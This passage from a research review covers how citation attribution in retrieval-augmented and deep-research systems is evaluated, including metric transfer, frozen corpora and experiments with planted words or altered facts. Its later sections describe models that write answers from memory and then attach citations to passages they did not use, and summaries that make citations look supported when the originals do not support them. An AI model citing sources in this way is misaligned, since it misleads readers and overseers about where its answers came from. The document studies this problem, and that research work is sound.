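In 85% of the disagreements about claims, the judge found full support and the researcher didn't, so the judge's support rate was about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. If the judge accepted 80% of the claims, for example, the researchers would have accepted about 58%, and kappa would be about 0.31. GPT-4o and TREC's assessors reached a kappa of 0.47 on the same yes-or-no question. With 80 claims, however, the 69% agreement rate could easily be off by ten points.

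### Splitting a report into claims

The researchers often said they found the claims from Elicit, a research assistant for scientific papers, confusing. If Elicit supplied a sixth of the claims, agreement on those claims was only about 39%, worse than tossing a coin. Average agreement rose when Elicit was left out, but removing the system with the lowest agreement would raise the average whatever the cause, so the increase doesn't prove that unclear claims were to blame. Hwang and colleagues had also converted all the reports to one format, which may have made Elicit's harder to read. Still, the increase and the researchers' complaints together suggest that some of the disagreement was about what a claim meant rather than what the source said.

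Rashkin and colleagues avoid this problem by having annotators settle what a sentence means before they look at the source. The researchers in the follow-up could skip a claim, but their instructions discouraged it, so someone who didn't understand a claim would probably have marked it as not fully supported. The judge had read the whole section and may have known what the claim referred to. The way the text was split could therefore explain some of the judge's apparent leniency, but not all of it, because the judge and the researchers still disagreed on a quarter of the claims from the other systems.

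Evaluators could measure this by adding an "unclear" label or by showing people the surrounding section. They could also have a model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, but then someone has to check the rewrites, because if the model fills in the wrong trial or year, the judge will be testing a claim the report never made.

### Do attribution metrics transfer between datasets?

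Few evaluators can pay experts to read thousands of citations, so most choose an automatic metric that did well on someone else's data. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether this is safe. They compared eight metrics:

- one that measures the overlap in words;
- two that compare embeddings of whole texts, and a blend of one of these with word overlap;
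- BERTScore, which matches individual words by their embeddings;
- two entailment models, one of them trained on fact-checking data;
- MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents.

The main data are 1,610 human judgments from AttributionBench, which combines four older datasets. One of them, Stanford-GenSearch, comes from the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues. HAGRID, a separate dataset, adds 2,150 judgments. The table shows each metric's AUROC, the probability that it scores a supported sentence higher than an unsupported one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

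| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | General entailment model | MiniCheck | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| LFQA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| HAGRID | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

No metric kept the same rank across the datasets. The general entailment model came first on AttributedQA but last on LFQA, where its performance was close to guessing. Between these two datasets, 23 of the 28 pairs of metrics changed order, giving a tau of −0.64. MiniCheck ranked anywhere from second to sixth, but its score was never more than 0.06 below the best. Ding and colleagues count this as a failure to transfer, because MiniCheck's gap to BERTScore on Stanford-GenSearch was too large to be due to chance. But staying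 that close to the best score is a fairly good result for someone who needs a default metric and has no labelled data. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test on eight more datasets, MiniCheck did best on four.

Choosing the metric with the best average on known datasets didn't work for a new one. Ding and colleagues left out each of the four AttributionBench datasets in turn, picked the best metric on the other three, and tested it on the one left out. On average, the chosen metric scored 0.17 below the best metric for that dataset. Three datasets are few to learn from, but many evaluators choose a metric using only one.

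It isn't clear why the entailment model did so badly on LFQA. Answer length doesn't seem to explain it, because HAGRID also has long answers and the model did best there. LFQA also has the longest evidence, averaging 321 words against 103 for AttributedQA, and entailment models may struggle to combine facts from many sentences. Within a single dataset, however, longer evidence lowered the model's score much less.

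Claude Opus 4.8, a language model used as a judge, was steadier, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets. It far outscored every other metric on ExpertQA, but it returned no usable score for 15% of the sampled items and cost about a hundred times as much. In a separate test on 160 items, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83, but with people at only about 0.47. As with Llama and GPT-4o at TREC, agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

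Ding and colleagues compared metrics on single sentences and didn't test whether the wrong metric would also rank systems incorrectly. A metric that fails on long evidence could misrank systems if one cites longer pages than another.

### Replacing the web with something fixed

The simplest way to deal with changing pages is to save what the agent read. The excerpts in ScholarQA-CS2 do this on a small scale. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence of a report with the notes written by the agent's research assistants (also language models), so they don't need to open any links. This shows whether the report is faithful to the notes, but if an assistant misread a page, the comparison won't catch the resulting error.

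Another approach is to save the pages and let agents search the copy. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark from DeepResearch Bench, does this with a tool called RetroSearch and has 89 research tasks. Agents' answers were about as good with the saved pages as on the live web, but that doesn't guarantee the same for later agents. An agent that searches in a new way, like System D in the heat pump example, may look for pages that nobody saved.

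Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built a fixed corpus around the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, which have short answers that are hard to find. They asked OpenAI's o3 for web pages that support each answer. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 gave no usable evidence and 137 for which they couldn't download at least one page, sometimes because o3 had invented the link. Human checks removed another 175, leaving 830 questions. They then added pages that look relevant but don't help, for a total of 100,195 documents.

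Because the corpus is fixed, researchers can change one part of a system at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with keyword search and 70.1% with a neural search model. But the corpus has about six pages of evidence for every 76 misleading ones, so finding the evidence is far easier than on the web. Its documents also average 5,179 words, sixteen times as long as the evidence in LFQA, so Ding's results are weak evidence of how well the metrics would work on them.

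*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a collection that was not built around the questions. ClimbMix has 553 million documents, which Nvidia assembled for training language models, and the 2026 TREC RAG track uses it too. This made the test more realistic, but most questions no longer worked, because every fact in a question needed a supporting document in ClimbMix. Only 80 of the 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus were kept. The final set has 423 questions from four benchmarks, and the developers had to reword, narrow or otherwise change 180 of them.

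CMASS breaks each question into the facts needed to answer it and records which documents support each fact. Because the facts are fixed, the judgments can be reused to evaluate later systems, as in BioGen's task with fixed sentences. However, language models made the judgments, and the pool of judged documents includes those found by three particular agents, so it favours those agents over new ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly but found supporting documents for only 75.5% of the facts. Without search, it answered 52.5% of the questions correctly.

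BrowseComp-Plus and CMASS score short answers and the documents an agent finds, so they don't test the citations in a long report. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) comes closer, because it uses language models to score reports, including how faithful they are to the retrieved sources. It also offers a free search service over two large public web crawls, with rankings that stay the same from run to run. The 2025 RAG track that Upadhyay and colleagues describe also has a fixed collection, but its answers are much shorter than a deep research report.

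Copyright limits what researchers can save and share. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses a frozen set of 1,062 scientific papers but has the full text of only 656. For the rest, a judge sees only a title, an abstract and a snippet, so a claim from the body of the paper may look unsupported. The released files contain a list of the papers and a program for rebuilding the set, but not the text itself, so two teams that rebuild it at different times may get different documents.

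## Two experiments on whether the cited source is where the sentence came from

An evaluator with a permanent copy of every cited page could still check only whether the pages support the answer. A language model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this from memory and then cite any retrieved passage that supports it. The citation would pass all the support tests described so far, although the model didn't use the passage to write the sentence.

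### Support and use

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which names a source that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which names a source that helped to produce it. TREC's assessors judge corroborative attribution.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation "correct" if the source supports the claim, and "faithful" if the source also had a causal influence on the claim. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the fact from that document. If the model wrote the answer from memory and cited the document because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues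 call post-rationalisation. Both cases produce the same sentence with the same citation, so an assessor has to give them the same grade.

Evaluators can't tell from a finished answer whether the cited source influenced it, but they can change what the model reads and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. The first alters the relevant fact in the cited document, which should make the model write something else or rely on other evidence. The second adds irrelevant text, and if the answer stays the same, the citations should too.

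### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. They gave it 1,444 questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages. Command R+ attaches each citation to a few words, often just a name. The researchers copied those words into a different document and asked the question again.

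One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and the model answered "Carl Weathers", citing documents 1 and 2. The researchers then added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The new answer cited the Nixon passage as well as documents 1 and 2.

| Document that received the words | Answers that repeated the words | Of these, answers that cited the doctored document |
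|---|---|---|
| Random document | 936 of 1,344 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant document that the answer hadn't cited | 476 of 702 | 273 (57%) |
| Document that the answer had cited for something else | 525 of 829 | 290 (55%) |

The abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the conclusion's wording, 57% of "such insertions", is more accurate. The figure is how often a trap worked, counting only answers that repeated the planted words. Including the answers that changed lowers it to 39% (273 of 702). Neither number estimates how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, since ordinary passages don't contain planted text.

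The Carl Weathers answer also kept its two original citations. The model may well have taken the name from document 1 and then cited every document in which the name appeared. That would be careless citing, but it wouldn't mean that the answer came from memory. Any assessor would reject the citation to Nixon's speech, so the experiment detects an error that assessors can see. The conclusion that errors they can't see are also common is an inference from that result.

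Wallat and colleagues checked whether the doctored documents could have supplied the answer. The first version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), doesn't include this check. When the model got only the doctored document, it produced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to about 40% when it got documents it had originally cited. Most doctored documents were evidently not the source of the answer. But the low rates are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the answers came from memory, because a model that writes from memory shouldn't need the right document. Command R+ may have declined to answer when the document didn't help, which would explain the low rates but leave open whether the answers came from memory.

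The study tested one model from 2024, at reduced numerical precision, on one set of questions. Cohere's prompt also makes the model write an answer without citations and then a second version with them, which may encourage it to attach sources afterwards. Applying the 57% to current systems would be unsafe.

### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the doctored passage only by dropping the original source. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

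When the planted words were added to a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The stricter citation rule is one likely reason these rates are so far below 57%, though the model and the counting method also differed.

Unlike Wallat and colleagues, Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same comparison without the planted words, as a control. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input. For random passages, it was 0.2%. The planted words therefore caused the citations to move.

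The control matters most for documents that the answer already cites elsewhere. Counting any citation to the doctored document gives a rate of 79% to 90%, but the rate without planting is 100%, because the researchers selected documents that the answer already cited. The high rate therefore doesn't show that planting caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues say they counted only citations for the planted words, so their 55% figure may avoid this problem.

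Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but they acknowledge another explanation. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the planted words were in the passage it cited. In the Batman case, the doctored summary mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so a lenient assessor might grade it as partial support. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

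They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None of the agents was measurably harder to mislead than the original model, and one was easier to mislead on the web pages (5.9% against 2.9%). A reward that ignores citations does not train a model to improve them. The agents had learned to search in several steps, but here they received five fixed passages, so they may behave differently in normal use.

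### Changing the fact itself

In the other test, reported in *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a year. They replaced it with a false one in all the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false number must have used the passages, while one that gives the original number presumably relied on memory. When the year in the passages was changed to 1952, one model still wrote that *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977, and cited three of the passages. When asked about the first iPhone, the same model gave the false year from the edited passages, 1967.

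Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers with a clear outcome came from memory. The rate was lowest for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters), rose to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion), and was highest for Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

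These rates depend heavily on how the researchers edit the text. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed only the body of each passage, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the right year. Changing the titles as well, and dropping questions that contained the answer, lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. Shifting the year by two to five years instead of 18 to 40 lowered it to 4.6%. A model may have read the passage and rejected the date as implausible, so Abbas and colleagues describe what they measure as resistance to contradicting evidence.

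The same model could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the edited text in 191 of these cases (87%). A model's ability to recall a fact is therefore weak evidence that it answered from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also conclude that support checking is inherently unable to detect this problem, because an entailment model did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. The conclusion is right for ordinary passages, but their experiment doesn't show it. They had removed the original value from every passage, so an answer from memory always cited a passage with a different number. A careful assessor would reject an answer of 1977 that cites a passage giving 1952. The entailment model missed the contradiction, which is a weakness of that model. No experiment is needed to show that support checking can't identify an answer from memory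 when memory and passage agree, because the passage supports the answer either way.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can directly study what makes it cite a source. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the internal state from one run into the other to see which parts made the model more likely to cite.

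The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name, here "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When Van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts they had identified by a factor of 1.2, the model added more than 90% of its missing citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. This suggests that the model's choice of what to cite is partly separate from its choice of what to write. The finding comes from one model and mostly from one-fact questions, but it fits the planting experiments, in which a few matching words were often enough to attract a citation.

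### When the model reads a shortened text

A citation can also have the opposite fault, where the sentence came indirectly from the source but the source doesn't support it. Some systems shorten the retrieved text before the model reads it, to save computation. If a program summarises five passages and the model cites the summary, an evaluator can compare the answer with either the summary or the original passages.

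In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer 944 factual questions from ASQA, with passages from Wikipedia, and 976 questions from QASPER about research papers. An entailment model measured citation precision by comparing each answer with the shortened text for the "emitted" score and with the original sentences for the "grounded" score. If a shortening method didn't record which sentences its text came from, a program picked the ten original sentences that shared the most words with it, and the entailment model kept each one that implied the whole shortened text on its own. If none did, the citation scored zero.

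| What the model read | ASQA, emitted | ASQA, grounded | QASPER, emitted | QASPER, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Selected whole sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Summary (RECOMP) | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Text with words deleted (LLMLingua-2) | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

RECOMP has by far the best citations on ASQA when they are judged against its own summaries, but almost the worst when they are judged against the original passages. Checking whole claims instead of citations gives a similar result, with 17% unsupported by the summaries and 88% unsupported by the originals. Mody calls this "attribution laundering". RECOMP also led to more correct answers on ASQA than the other ways of shortening the text to a nominal quarter, although its summaries averaged only 8% of the original length. A developer who looked only at answers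 and emitted scores would therefore choose RECOMP.

The grounded scores are probably too low, though. One summary begins "Virginia has 34 state parks and 17 state forests". If the two numbers come from different original sentences, neither sentence implies the whole summary, and the program finds no source. The answer that Virginia has 34 state parks then scores zero, even if one of the originals states it. The program found no source for about 59% of the summaries. LLMLingua-2 only deletes words, so a developer could track where the remaining words came from, but Mody's version didn't.

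Mody warns that the same entailment model both selects the original sentences and scores the citations, so its errors can reinforce each other, and that nobody has compared the scores with human judgments. The published averages suggest the errors are substantial. The model found an original sentence that implied the summary in 41% of cases, and 86% of citations passed when it compared the answer with the summary. If a sentence implies the summary and the summary implies the answer, the sentence also implies the answer. Assuming one summary per question, the two groups must overlap in at least about 0.41 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.27 of cases, so the grounded score should be at least that high. It was 0.12, so the model must have accepted some sentences that don't imply the summary or rejected some that do imply the answer.

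As a check, Mody rescored 100 questions from each dataset with TRUE, the entailment model used in ALCE. For RECOMP on ASQA, the scores were 0.78 and 0.13, and the grounded score was 0.14 when TRUE also selected the original sentences. The gap doesn't depend on one model, but the two models shared some training data and worked from the same ten candidates under the same rule. Ding and colleagues found that an entailment model can do well on one dataset and little better than guessing on another, so human judgments of a few hundred of these citations would be more convincing than a third model. So far, there is good evidence that the gap exists, but not that it's as large as 0.74.

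### Who needs to know which source the system used?

Someone who wants to verify that Virginia has 34 state parks needs a reliable page that says so. It makes little difference to this reader whether the model retrieved the page before or after writing the answer. An answer written from memory with a good source added later is more useful to them than an uncited one.

Someone who wants to know why the system gave an answer needs to know whether it came from the cited source. When a hospital corrects an outdated guideline in its database, the system's answers won't change if the model writes from memory and only cites the guideline. Wallat and colleagues also argue that in law and medicine, where checking a document takes expertise, people judge an answer by the reputation of its source, which makes sense only if the answer came from that source.

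How a system picks its sources can also matter to the first reader, because a model that writes an answer and then looks for sources that support it may leave out those that contradict it, as in the BioGen example about enlarged tonsils.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that systems should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source when they answer from memory. Under the TREC RAG track's rules, a sentence with no cited passage would count as unsupported, so a system would score higher by citing a matching passage instead.

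To measure whether a system used the passages it cites, evaluators have to change the passages and rerun the system, or examine the model's internal computations. TREC's assessors can't do either with a stored run, which contains only the finished answers and their citations.
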